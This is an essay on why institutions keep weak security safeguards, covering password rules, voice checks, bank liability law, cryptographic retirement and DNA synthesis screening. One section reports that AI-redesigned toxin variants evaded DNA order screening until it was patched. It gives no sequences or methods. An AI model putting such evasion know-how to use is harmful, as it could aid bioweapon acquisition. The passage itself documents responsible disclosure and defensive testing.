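Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the claim that longer passwords are necessary, because somebody might still guess his password.

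The weaker claim that a measure improves security is almost as hard to refute. If people with and without the measure fall victim equally often, a defender can reply that it is a backup that matters only when other defenses fail, that attackers are using an easier route for now, or that the attack is too rare for a difference to show. Suppose the attack hits one in a million unprotected customers each year, and the measure halves that risk. A bank would expect five victims a year among five million unprotected customers and two or three among five million protected ones, but chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

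Any of these replies may be true, so the dispute can go on indefinitely. Herley concludes that defences only accumulate, since a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. In a 2016 lecture, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, he gives the example of websites that hide a password while the user types it. In June 2009 the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with a proposal to stop doing this, but a week later he wrote that he had probably been wrong.

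Herley's conclusion is too strong as a description of what institutions do. The IRS dropped its knowledge questions, and an institution can remove a measure because of its cost without proving it useless. The logic also applies only to claims without a deadline or stated conditions, as Herley acknowledges. A bank's claim that a measure will cut account thefts by a fifth within a year, for example, can be shown to be false.

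A voice check can be defeated many times in ordinary use without anyone noticing, because an impostor who passes it looks like a customer. The check relies on a capability assumption, a claim about what attackers cannot do, in this case that nobody but the customer can produce the customer's voice. Herley points out that a single successful attack exposes a mistake in such an assumption, but he also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. In a demonstration they do, because the attacker announces what he has done. Cox's one call was therefore better evidence about the assumption than Lloyds' fraud figures.

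Still, one successful attack shows only that a safeguard can be defeated, not that many thieves will defeat it. An institution can also respond by claiming that the check helps as one of several layers, rather than that it is enough by itself. The new claim may well be true, but hardly anything could refute it, whereas one attack could refute the old claim. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the measure has failed.

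### Who finds out, and when

| Who or what reveals the failure | What it can show | When it comes | How an institution can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal losses | That the attack pays | After the damage | Call it an isolated case, or book it as general fraud |
| Journalists | That the attack works on a live system | Once the tools are cheap and easy to use | Point out that it was one test, on the reporter's own account |
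| Independent researchers | How often the attack works, and why | Often before criminals use it | Say that laboratory conditions are unrealistic |
| Auditors | Whether the institution follows an existing rule | Often years after the rule | Agree, and write a plan |
| Paid testers | How often the institution's own system fails | Whenever somebody orders a test | Narrow the test, or keep the results private |
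| Insurers | Which weaknesses cost money across many firms | After enough claims | Pay a higher premium |

Journalists exposed the weakness of voiceprints at Lloyds and Centrelink. Criminals got past the identity questions on the IRS's Get Transcript service, and the IRS noticed only because emails bounced. Most of the evidence that CAPTCHAs fail comes from researchers. A researcher also defeated German video identification calls, and he did so on live services, so nobody could dismiss the attack as one that worked only in a laboratory.

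Auditors usually compare what an institution does with a standard. GAO could criticise four agencies in 2019 for using knowledge questions because NIST had restricted them two years earlier. Before that restriction, an auditor might have found nothing wrong.

Paid testers are in the best position to notice that a safeguard has failed, because they can attack the real system repeatedly with permission, but the institution decides what they may try and who reads the results. Khan and Thorat (2026) report in *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* that few companies that make DNA to order are known to test themselves this way, and that outsiders don't know how thoroughly they do it or what they find. A company that discloses a weakness risks damage to its reputation and possibly legal trouble, while its competitors can stay silent.

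Insurers could in principle spot a pattern that no single bank can see, but if banks don't record which check failed, insurers can't learn it from the banks' claims. There is no sign that an insurer exposed any of the four failures.

Institutions can deny even strong evidence that a safeguard has failed. Khan and Thorat describe an experiment in which Kevin Esvelt's team at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, tried to get orders for DNA from ricin, a deadly toxin, and the 1918 influenza virus past the screening at DNA synthesis companies. Most of the companies shipped the orders. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry's main association, responded that the system had worked as intended. This could be reasonable, because companies also vet their customers, and a known biosecurity researcher might deserve to pass. But in that case the experiment had tested only the screening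 of sequences, and the industry still needed to test the vetting.

### How DNA companies found and fixed a weakness

The same industry handled a different failure much better. DNA carries the instructions for proteins, and laboratories can order the DNA for a particular protein online. The companies that sell it compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. This screening relies on dangerous proteins resembling known ones, so it could miss a toxin redesigned to have a different sequence but still work.

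In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop at the University of Washington, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether openly available AI tools for designing proteins had made this assumption false. They generated thousands of altered versions of ricin on a computer. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run these designs through their screening software, which missed them.

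Horvitz and Wittmann told a few trusted people about the flaw, including biosecurity officials at the White House, but not the public. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) describes how they borrowed a procedure from computer security, in which a small response team prepares a fix before announcing the flaw. Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two.

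A fix for one toxin might not work for others, so the group, which now included developers of screening software, built a larger test. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* (2025) reports that it covered 62 controlled toxins and 10 viral proteins, with roughly 76,000 altered versions. Before the patches, the tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. Results varied widely between tools, and eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that in some cases detection of ricin variants fell to zero. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (2024) reports that after the patches, the tools caught an average of 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated as more likely to work.

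In July 2024 the group told the IGSC's members about the weakness and where to get the new software. It published the work in *Science* in October 2025. Wittmann said the group had spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what it could safely publish. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, now decides who may see the sensitive data.

The companies moved far faster than any institution in the four identity cases, but their decision was easier. They could update their software and keep screening, whereas a bank whose voice check has been defeated may have to abandon it.

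The 97% figure is an average across tools, and people who develop or use those tools helped write the study. They were the right people to fix the problem, but they had an interest in a good result. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the altered versions, caught or missed, would have been dangerous. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools it tested might not be able to change a protein enough to escape the patched software while keeping it working.

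*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., July 2026) tested the patched tools on shorter pieces of DNA. Two of the four tools did well without further changes. One of the others missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both improved. The test used only altered proteins that at least three of the four tools had caught in the earlier study, so it reveals little about whether the tools now catch the proteins that most of them missed in that study.

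The main weakness remains because the patched tools still compare sequences with known proteins. If AI models become able to design working toxins that barely resemble natural ones, the tools will fail again. Wittmann and colleagues judge that current design models mostly can't do this. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes screening proteins by function instead, starting with toxins, but no such system is ready for use.

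No one knows how many people have tried to order something dangerous. In an NPR report, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), James Diggans of Twist said that the company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years, and that the number of people attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". He may be right, but Twist could only refer orders that looked suspicious, and for most of those years its software would probably have missed a redesigned toxin.

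### What an institution would have to write down

Diggans also told Microsoft Research that he would like the study repeated every six months, because its design tools were already two years old. Few institutions test their own safeguards on such a schedule. To notice a failure, an institution would need a record of the assumption the safeguard depends on, the test that would refute it, who runs the test and how often. For a bank's voice check, the record might look like this.

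| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Thieves cannot cheaply produce a customer's voice |
| Test that would refute it | Clone the voices of 300 volunteers with the best cheap software and call the live line; the assumption fails if more than three clones pass |
| Who runs it | A team outside both the phone-banking department and the supplier |
| How often | Every six months, and whenever much better cloning software comes out |

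The bank has to set the limit before the test, or it can decide afterwards that any result was acceptable. It also needs enough volunteers to estimate the success rate precisely. If none of 300 clones passes, the bank can be about 95% confident that clones of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. If none of only 20 passes, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

Choosing the tester is harder, because the people who know the system best usually have something to lose if it fails. Khan and Thorat suggest that governments could pay for outside tests of DNA screening, which would also spare careful companies a cost that their competitors avoid. A bank could hire outside testers itself, as long as they choose the attacks and report to someone with the authority to switch off the voice check.

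## Why keep a safeguard known to be weak, and when is that right?

Institutions often keep a safeguard after they learn that it is weak. It is hard to tell how much institutions themselves caused the delay over voiceprints, because cloning software improved while managers were deciding. Forced password changes, which many organisations require every few months, are a clearer test. They work badly because of how users respond to them, and attackers needed no new ability to defeat them, so the reasons for keeping them must lie with the institutions or the rules they follow.

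### The 90-day password

A forced password change is meant to cut off an intruder who has stolen a password and wants to keep using it. It does nothing to stop a thief who takes everything on the first day. If the theft happens at a random point in a 90-day cycle, the intruder has 45 days on average before the password expires.

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) introduced a 90-day limit on passwords in January 2003, according to *ATN Alters Password Procedure* (2003) in the student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, three computer scientists at the university, tested whether such limits worked. They obtained the scrambled passwords of 10,374 closed UNC accounts, with 4 to 15 successive passwords for each, and recovered at least one password for about three-quarters of the accounts. They then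 wrote a program that started from an old password and tried small alterations, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2", beginning with those most likely to succeed. The most successful single alteration replaced a 1 with a 2.

With unlimited guesses, as an attacker might have against an encrypted file, the program found a later password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each. On a login page that allows only a few tries, it could get into 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average.

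These percentages leave out accounts for which the researchers had recovered no usable password, and those probably belonged to the more careful users. With unlimited guesses, the program would still have broken about 31% of all the accounts even if it had failed on all of those. But the 17% figure means that a forced change would stop most intruders at a login page. The rule therefore still has some value, though it requires every user to learn a new password four times a year.

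NIST recommended regular password changes until 2017, when it said that services "SHOULD NOT" require them without evidence that someone had compromised the password. Its reasons were that people choose weaker passwords if they know they will soon have to change them, and that they alter the old ones in predictable ways (quoted in Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions*, 2024). The evidence is better for the second reason, since one survey that Apthorpe and colleagues review found that new passwords were usually about as secure as the ones they replaced.

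Apthorpe and colleagues also read the published policies of 135 American and Canadian colleges, chosen from rankings of September 2023, and found that forced changes were still common. Most of these colleges were highly ranked, so a lack of money or expertise is not an obvious explanation.

UNC was slow to act on its own researchers' findings.

| Date | What happened at UNC or NIST |
|---|---|
| January 2003 | UNC introduces the 90-day limit |
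| October 2010 | Zhang and colleagues publish their study of UNC passwords |
| January 2013 | A UNC committee discusses moving to yearly changes |
| June 2017 | NIST advises against scheduled changes |
| May 2019 | UNC moves from 91 days to yearly changes |
| December 2025 | UNC reviews its standard and keeps the yearly change |

In 2013 the committee expected the necessary consultation to take six to ten months (The Daily Tar Heel, 2013), but the change came more than six years later. Everett (2019), a security architect at the university who had helped Zhang and colleagues get their data, announced it and cited both NIST and the university's computer science department. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Passwords, Pass-phrases, and Other Authentication Methods Standard* still requires users to change their passwords every year, and every 91 days on older systems that can't meet the newer requirements.

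Technical work accounted for part of the delay. Everett wrote that his colleagues had made progress over the previous few years on limiting password guessing and securing the password databases, and the 2019 change came with a better test of password strength. But this can't explain why UNC still required a yearly change. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *University login, password changes coming March 24* (2019) announced the end of password expiry dates two months before UNC's change.

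### Five possible explanations

At least five things could make an institution keep a safeguard it knows is weak. More than one may apply to the same institution, but each implies a prediction that could turn out false.

| Explanation | How it would work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A customary check protects the institution in a dispute | The institution keeps the check after the standard has changed, though no other rule requires it |
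| Costs to others | Customers lose time to the check and the institution doesn't | Institutions that lose business through inconvenience keep the check just as long |
| Blame | Whoever removes a check has to answer for later losses, and nobody has to answer for keeping it | Managers remove checks as readily as they add them |
| Oversight | People who want to improve security think of additions and not of removals | The institution discusses removal and keeps the check anyway |
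| Imitation | Having the same checks as respected peers looks responsible | Similar institutions have very different rules |

### How a customary check protects a bank

US law on business payments gives banks a reason to do what other banks do. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt, the bank normally bears the loss if it makes a transfer that its customer didn't authorise. It can shift the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith. Courts judge reasonableness by several things, including the procedures that similar banks use, and don't require the procedure to be the best available.

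The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this test to security questions in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012). In May 2009 thieves made six transfers totaling $588,851 from the Ocean Bank account of Patco, a small building company in Maine. They had an employee's password and the answers to her security questions. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407, which left Patco with a loss of $345,444.

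Ocean Bank could point out that it had responded to its regulators. In October 2005, the federal agencies that supervise banks had issued guidance in which they judged a password alone inadequate for high-risk transactions and recommended a second kind of evidence of identity, several layers of security or other suitable controls. The bank then bought a system that scored each transfer for risk and asked security questions if the score was high or the sum was above a threshold.

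In June 2008 the bank lowered that threshold from $100,000 to $1, so Patco's staff had to answer the questions for every payment. This made the questions weaker, because a keylogger, a hidden program that records what someone types, now had at least one chance a week to capture the answers. Whether a keylogger caused this theft was in dispute. The company that supplied the questions had warned in 2005 that they were less secure than other methods and suitable only as a short-term measure.

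The scoring, however, worked. Patco's payments usually scored between 10 and 214 out of 1,000, and the first fraudulent transfer scored 790. But a high score only triggered the same questions as an ordinary payment, and nobody at the bank was looking at the scores.

A lower court decided in 2011 that the bank's procedures were reasonable, but the First Circuit reversed that decision in July 2012. According to the law firm Proskauer, this was the first time a federal appeals court had rejected a bank's claim that its procedures were commercially reasonable. The judges left open whether Patco had obligations of its own and suggested that the two sides consider settling.

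The case is consistent with the liability explanation, even though a common type of check failed to protect the bank. The judges objected to the bank's failures taken together and did not hold that security questions were unreasonable in themselves. One of their main reasons was that other banks did more. By 2009 many banks in New England gave business customers tokens, small devices that generate one-time passwords, and those without tokens commonly had staff check suspicious transfers. If every bank had relied on questions alone, Ocean Bank would have had a better defence. The law therefore gives a bank much more reason to improve when its competitors do than to go first.

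A bank can also lose in court for ignoring warning signs, whatever its competitors do. In *Experi-Metal v. Comerica Bank*, a court in Michigan sided with the customer because the bank had approved transfers despite several such signs and so had not acted in good faith, according to *Bank Might Bear Loss for Fraudulent Money Transfers Initiated From Its Website* on Eric Goldman's blog.

Liability and compliance explain some forced password changes well. The University System of New Hampshire no longer requires scheduled changes for ordinary users, but its *Password Best Practices* keeps a 90-day limit for accounts that process card payments, presumably because of the card industry's security rules. Apthorpe and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Gerlitz and colleagues found that some German companies kept forced changes because rules in industries such as finance still required them.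 Before 2017, UNC could have given a similar reason, because NIST recommended regular changes. After 2017, this explanation fits UNC poorly, because the university could have cited NIST in defence of dropping the rule.

### Who pays for the inconvenience

A strict password rule costs a website little if its users can't go elsewhere. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, compared the rules of 75 websites to see which were strictest and why. They measured strictness by the weakest password a site allowed:

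strength in bits = N × log₂ C

where N is the minimum length and C is the number of characters available for each position. A six-digit PIN scores 19.9 bits, which corresponds to a million possibilities. Eight characters drawn from capitals, small letters and digits score 47.6.

| Type of website | Median minimum strength |
|---|---|
| Commercial (.com) | 19.9 bits |
| Banks and brokerages | 31.0 bits |
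| Universities (.edu) | 43.7 bits |
| Government (.gov) | 47.6 bits |
| Any site whose users can choose another provider | 19.9 bits |
| Any site whose users have no such choice | 41.5 bits |

Florêncio and Herley found no sign that a site's size, the value of its accounts or the number of attacks on it led to stricter rules. PayPal, which phishers imitated more than any other site in the comparison, required only 26.6 bits. Sites had looser rules when annoying people would lose them money. Amazon may lose a sale when a customer forgets a password, whereas a student who can't log in still has to use the university's website.

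Forced password changes follow the same pattern. Florêncio and Herley list an expiry interval for 14 of the sites, of which ten belong to universities, four to government agencies, and none to banks or online shops.

This is good evidence that inconvenience to others matters, though it is only a correlation. Universities and government agencies differ from shops in other ways. Florêncio and Herley suggest that they may be under more pressure to follow official guidelines, in which case the explanation would be compliance instead. Some sites also don't fit the pattern. MIT required only 31 bits although its students couldn't choose another provider, and USAJobs, the government's recruitment site, required 52.7 bits although its users could.

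The explanation also works for CAPTCHAs, which burden visitors far more than attackers. It works differently for voiceprints, which save callers time, because the burden a bank could shift to others is the loss from fraud. US rules limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it within two days of discovering it, so the bank pays for most of its own mistakes. Business customers such as Patco have less protection. If weak checks stay in place because others bear the burden, we should expect banks to replace them sooner for consumers than for businesses.

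### Why removing a check is harder than adding one

In 2009 a thief stole 32 million passwords from the games company RockYou, which had stored them in plain text. RockYou responded by requiring longer and more complicated passwords. Florêncio and Herley point out that this would not have helped, because the thief got every password, strong or weak.

*Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, defines the term as effort in the name of safety that takes time and attention without making the work safer. The researchers held three focus groups with 29 construction safety experts and spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 sites. They also summarise earlier research, which found that organisations add safety tasks more easily than they remove them. Accidents and outside pressure regularly prompt additions, but organisations have few occasions to consider what to remove. AIHS's *Construction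 safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that some practices survive out of habit long after the conditions that justified them have changed. According to myosh, which sells safety software, the organisations in one study did not require evidence before adding an activity.

These findings don't explain why removal is harder. One possible reason is that managers fear blame. A manager who drops a check will have to explain any theft that follows, even if the check would not have prevented it, but will rarely have to explain the hours people spend on a check that stays in place. Raheemy and colleagues cite work by Lim and colleagues (2025) that lists defensive paperwork and blame-shifting among the sources of clutter, which somewhat supports this account.

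People who are trying to improve something may also not think of removing anything. This could explain RockYou's response, but a wish to avoid blame would explain it equally well, because a new rule is a visible response to an embarrassing breach. An organisation is also less likely than an individual to overlook removal for long, since its users complain and its committees review its rules.

UNC's history helps distinguish the two explanations. The university may have overlooked removal before 2010. But by January 2013, less frequent password changes were the only item on a committee's agenda, so oversight can't explain the next six years. Blame is a better explanation. Both the 2013 proposal and the 2019 revision combined less frequent changes with stronger passwords, which would have let whoever approved them say that security had improved. But the combination was also sensible, and Zhang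 and colleagues had suggested something similar, so it is weak evidence of motive.

Managers in computer security have better reasons than builders to be careful about removing a safeguard. Thieves may well try a bank once they hear it has dropped a check, but a scaffold doesn't become more dangerous because someone hears that the inspection form is gone.

### Copying respected institutions

An organisation may also keep a check because its peers have it and dropping it would look careless. By 2010, forced password changes had been standard practice for over 25 years, and Zhang and colleagues wrote that almost everyone accepted them as a basic principle. A security officer who questioned them would have had to disagree with most of the profession.

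Florêncio and Herley found some signs of copying. Universities had similarly strict password rules, and so did government agencies. Of the ten universities that forced password changes, six required one about every six months. They may have copied one another, but six months is also an obvious interval to choose. Across all 75 sites, there was little sign of a common standard. One site allowed six-digit PINs, and another required a dozen characters of several kinds.

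Imitation should also speed up removal once a few respected institutions have gone first. Apthorpe and colleagues chose highly ranked colleges partly because others tend to follow them, but forced changes were still prevalent at these colleges, so others had few examples of removal to copy. This is consistent with imitation but doesn't explain why the leading colleges had kept forced changes themselves.

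For UNC, compliance is a good explanation until 2017. After that, the best explanations are fear of blame and the fact that users bear the burden, though one university's history isn't enough to tell which mattered more. In the German study, some organisations still wrongly believed that regular password changes improved their security overall, a simpler reason that institutional theories tend to miss.

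### What a weak check can still do

An institution can have good reasons to keep a weak safeguard. The most obvious is that the safeguard still stops some attackers. Even when software can solve a CAPTCHA, solving it may cost a spammer more than a new account is worth.

Whether that is enough depends on the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university has 30,000 users, each password change takes five minutes, and an hour of a user's time is worth $20. Changing passwords four times a year then takes 10,000 hours, which costs $200,000. If shutting out an intruder prevents $2,000 of damage, the rule has to shut out 100 intruders a year to break even. If it shuts out about 83% of intruders, as Zhang and colleagues' result for login pages suggests, about 120 intruders a year would have to hold a stolen password and still want access when it expires. With yearly changes, the cost falls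 to $50,000 and the number of intruders to about 30, but each has four times as long on average before losing access. A university that handles secret research might have that many such intruders, but most universities probably don't.

A weak rule can also serve a purpose other than its original one. At University College London, Becker, Parkin and Sasse studied a system that let people keep stronger passwords for longer, which made forced changes a mild penalty for choosing a weak one. Over one 12-month period, the average password lifetime rose from 146 to 170 days as users chose stronger passwords. However, users were four times as likely to need a reset for a password that lasted more than 300 days as for one that lasted 100. Strong passwords also don't protect against phishing, which Everett considered the greatest threat to passwords at UNC.

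Removing a safeguard can make things worse if the institution isn't ready to replace it. NIST advises against scheduled password changes, but it also says services must force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised a password. A service that can't detect stolen passwords would drop the schedule without replacing it. UNC checks passwords against lists of leaked ones when users choose them, so a yearly change at least repeats that check. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a yearly change, though checking existing passwords whenever a new list comes out would be better. Some of the organisations in the German study kept forced changes while introducing a second login step, which also seems reasonable as long as the introduction doesn't go on indefinitely.

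The fallback may also be weaker than the safeguard. For example, the Australian Taxation Office's security questions may be weaker than its voiceprints. If some customers can't use the better replacements, and an institution withdraws a weak check before it has an alternative for them, it protects their accounts partly by preventing them from using those accounts.

### The arithmetic of layers

The usual defence of a weak check, that it is only one of several, works only if the same attackers don't get past all of them. Suppose that 1% of attackers can pass each of two checks. If the checks are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't make an attacker more likely to pass the other, then

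0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

so only 0.01% of attackers, or one in 10,000, pass both. That would be excellent protection from two imperfect checks.

Now suppose that one set of tools, say a voice cloner and a database of leaked personal details, passes the first check 60% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Then

0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

and 54% of the attackers who have these tools get through. Even this assumes that, among them, success at one check is unrelated to success at the other. If everyone who passed the first check also passed the second, the figure would be 60%.

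An institution can miss this if it tests each check separately. In the next example, only one attacker in 100 has the tools.

| Attackers | Share of all attackers | Pass the first check | Pass the second check | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tools | 99% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| With the tools | 1% | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| All | 100% | 1.59% | 1.89% | 0.55% |

Each check stops more than 98% of attackers. Multiplying the two average pass rates suggests that 0.03% of attackers would pass both, but the true figure is about 18 times as high. As the tools spread, the share of attackers who pass both rises towards 54%.

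Patco's losses are an example of the same problem. An employee typed the password and the answers on the same keyboard, so a keylogger could record both, and the court noted that this made the questions a poor backstop. A phone call to the customer would have been much closer to an independent check, because it doesn't go through the infected computer. A token is somewhere in between, because a thief can steal a one-time password as the customer types it but has to use it within seconds and can't reuse it for the next transfer.

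The same arithmetic also gives a reason to keep a weak layer. If the institution in the example dropped the first check, the success rate of attackers with the tools would rise from 54% to 90%, which means two-thirds more break-ins. Dropping the second check would raise the rate only to 60%. The first check is worth keeping if it is cheap, even though it fails more often than not. The danger is that the institution still believes the one-in-10,000 figure and lets anyone who passes both checks move large sums.

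### When keeping it is justified

A weak safeguard is worth keeping if it still stops enough attacks to cover its cost, including the time of customers. It may also be worth keeping for a while if its removal would leave people with something worse or with no access at all. In either case, the institution should also:

- test the safeguard against current attacks, both alone and together with the other checks;
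- use the results to limit what someone who passes can do;
- bear the losses when the safeguard fails;
- name a person who has to decide by a set date whether to keep it.

The second condition often allows a compromise. A benefits agency could accept a voice as proof of identity when a caller wants to hear the date of the next payment, but not when a caller wants to change the bank account that receives it. Callers who can't use any other method would keep some access by phone, and a thief with a cloned voice would gain little.

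Institutions are most likely to resist the condition that they bear the losses. Ocean Bank's agreement with Patco said that use of the password "constitutes authentication of all transactions", which treats a transfer made with a stolen password as the customer's own. A British ombudsman made a similar mistake when he counted it in a bank's favour that a voice supposedly could not be imitated. If an institution can treat a passed check as proof against the customer, it has little reason to find out how often thieves pass it. A bank that has to refund the money will want to know, and it can then decide whether the check is worth its cost. A fair objection is that customers would become careless if they never lost anything. Article 4A partly addresses this by denying interest on the refund to a business that takes too long to report a theft.

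Setting a date to decide whether to keep a safeguard is useful only if removing it is a real option. UNC reviewed its password standard in December 2025 and has scheduled the next review for December 2028. It may have had good reasons to keep the yearly password change, but the standard doesn't include any, so the next reviewer won't be able to check whether they still hold.

After the theft from Patco, Ocean Bank's staff began reviewing transfers with high risk scores and phoning customers about unusual ones. The bank could then have kept asking security questions without much harm, because a thief who knew the answers would still have had to get past an employee looking at a risk score of 790.

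## What gets an obsolete safeguard retired?

Cryptographers have retired several widely used safeguards since the 1990s, some before anybody could defeat them in practice. Cryptographers had an advantage over the banks and agencies in the earlier cases because they quantify how much work they assume an attacker must do. When somebody finds a better attack, they can calculate how much protection has been lost.

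### Work as a measure of security

Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, a string of bits. An attacker who knows no shortcut can try every key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A cryptographic method has n bits of security strength if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. Temoshok and colleagues require at least 112 bits for the keys that protect a login against phishing.

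Strength equals key length only if the attacker has no shortcut. RSA, a common method for encrypting data and signing documents, needs much longer keys because its public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) sets out what an attacker can do after finding them:

φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1)

d ≡ e⁻¹ (mod φ(N))

Here e is the other part of the public key, and d is the private key, which lets the attacker read messages or forge signatures. If p is 5 and q is 11, then N is 55 and φ(N) is 40. If e is 3, then d is 27, because 3 × 27 is 81, one more than a multiple of 40.

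The work of factoring a number grows quickly with its length. According to *CUDA-MPQS* (2026), one program needed about one hour on a single processor core to factor a 100-digit number and 11,664 hours to factor a 150-digit one. NIST rates a 1,024-bit RSA key at about 80 bits of strength, a 2,048-bit key at 112 and a 3,072-bit key at 128.

### DES and the wait for a replacement

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Its 56-bit key allowed about 72 quadrillion possibilities, and critics argued from the start that this was too few. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, proved them right with a machine that cost less than $250,000. It found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys until one worked.

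NIST had started looking for a successor to DES in 1997, but the winner of its competition, AES, became a standard only in November 2001. In 1999, NIST limited DES to older systems and recommended Triple DES, which applies the same method three times, as a stopgap. It withdrew DES in May 2005, a retirement lag of six years and ten months. For almost half of that time, NIST had no new standard to replace it.

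### SHA-1 and the browsers

SHA-1 reduces a file of any size to a 160-bit fingerprint. Digital signatures usually cover the fingerprint, not the file, so a forger who can make two files with the same fingerprint can get the harmless one signed and swap in the other. Finding such a pair, called a collision, should take about 2⁸⁰ steps. In February 2005 three Chinese cryptographers announced a method that needed 2⁶⁹, about 2,000 times fewer, though nobody carried out the attack then.

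Websites used SHA-1 in certificates, the signed statements that let a browser check that it has reached the real site. Replacing a certificate took some work and protected mostly other people, so website owners had little reason to hurry until browser makers gave them one. Microsoft announced in November 2013 that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates in 2017, and in 2014 Google announced that Chrome would show increasingly serious warnings. The companies that sell certificates agreed to stop issuing SHA-1 ones from January 2016. Owners who did nothing would then lose visitors, which was a much stronger incentive than a small risk of forgery.

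Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 web certificates in late January 2017. Four weeks later, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, published the first collision, two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The retirement lag for web certificates, measured from that collision, was slightly negative, although almost 12 years had passed since the theoretical attack.

Browser makers could not force devices that don't browse the web to stop using SHA-1. In February 2016 the payment company Worldpay needed new SHA-1 certificates because more than 10,000 of its card terminals could not handle anything newer, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, agreed to an exception. Cloudflare estimated in 2015 that the SHA-1 deadline would also leave more than 37 million people with old phones unable to reach encrypted websites.

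NIST moved sooner than the browsers in barring federal agencies from making new SHA-1 signatures after 2013, but it was much slower to end all remaining uses. It didn't set an end date for these until December 2022, and the date it chose, 31 December 2030, is nearly 14 years after the public collision. In some of these uses a collision doesn't help an attacker, which makes the delay less alarming.

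### 1,024-bit RSA, retired before the break

NIST stopped approving 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013, and certificate companies moved to 2,048 bits at about the same time. Nobody had factored a 1,024-bit key by then, and the record was 768 bits. NIST acted on a forecast of how much computing power an attacker would be able to afford.

The forecast has held up. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used the company's Claude model to adapt factoring software and factored an 896-bit number, 16 days after another team set a record with a slightly smaller one, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The job took ten days and used about as much computing as 30 graphics processors running for a year (Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

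A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much harder longer keys are:

work ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work to break as an 896-bit one, or about 900 GPU-years. At an assumed $2 an hour per processor, that is about $16 million. A government could afford that, but a thief would find it worthwhile only for a very valuable key. A 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one.

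In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had made 1,024-bit RSA easier to attack. They reduced the work needed to forge signatures and to factor keys, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, puts the saving in computation at a factor of 3.5, which is less than two bits of strength, and says one forgery takes four billion queries. If a system answered a thousand queries a second, the forgery would take 46 days, which should give someone time to notice it.

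Organisations that met the 2013 deadline lost nothing in November 2026. Those that still rely on 1,024-bit keys have less protection than they thought, and there are probably many of them, because nobody could make every user upgrade. The 2018 rules for signing email, for example, still allowed keys of this length.

| Safeguard | Public demonstration | Retirement | Retirement lag |
|---|---|---|---|
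| DES, as a federal standard | July 1998 | May 2005 | 6 years 10 months |
| SHA-1, certificates in Chrome | February 2017 | January 2017 | None (retired a month early) |
| SHA-1, all federal uses | February 2017 | End of 2030, planned | 13 years 10 months |
| 1,024-bit RSA, new federal signatures | No key factored; cheaper attacks announced November 2026 | End of 2013 | None (retired almost 13 years before those attacks) |

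### The move to quantum-resistant encryption

A large quantum computer could break RSA at any practical key length, using a method that mathematicians have known since 1994. Nobody has built one yet, but governments have set dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The main US document is the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June. It does not cover national security systems, because the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the rules for those. EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026) gives the deadline for new purchases of national security systems.

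| Systems | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National security systems, new purchases | Quantum-resistant methods | 1 January 2027 |
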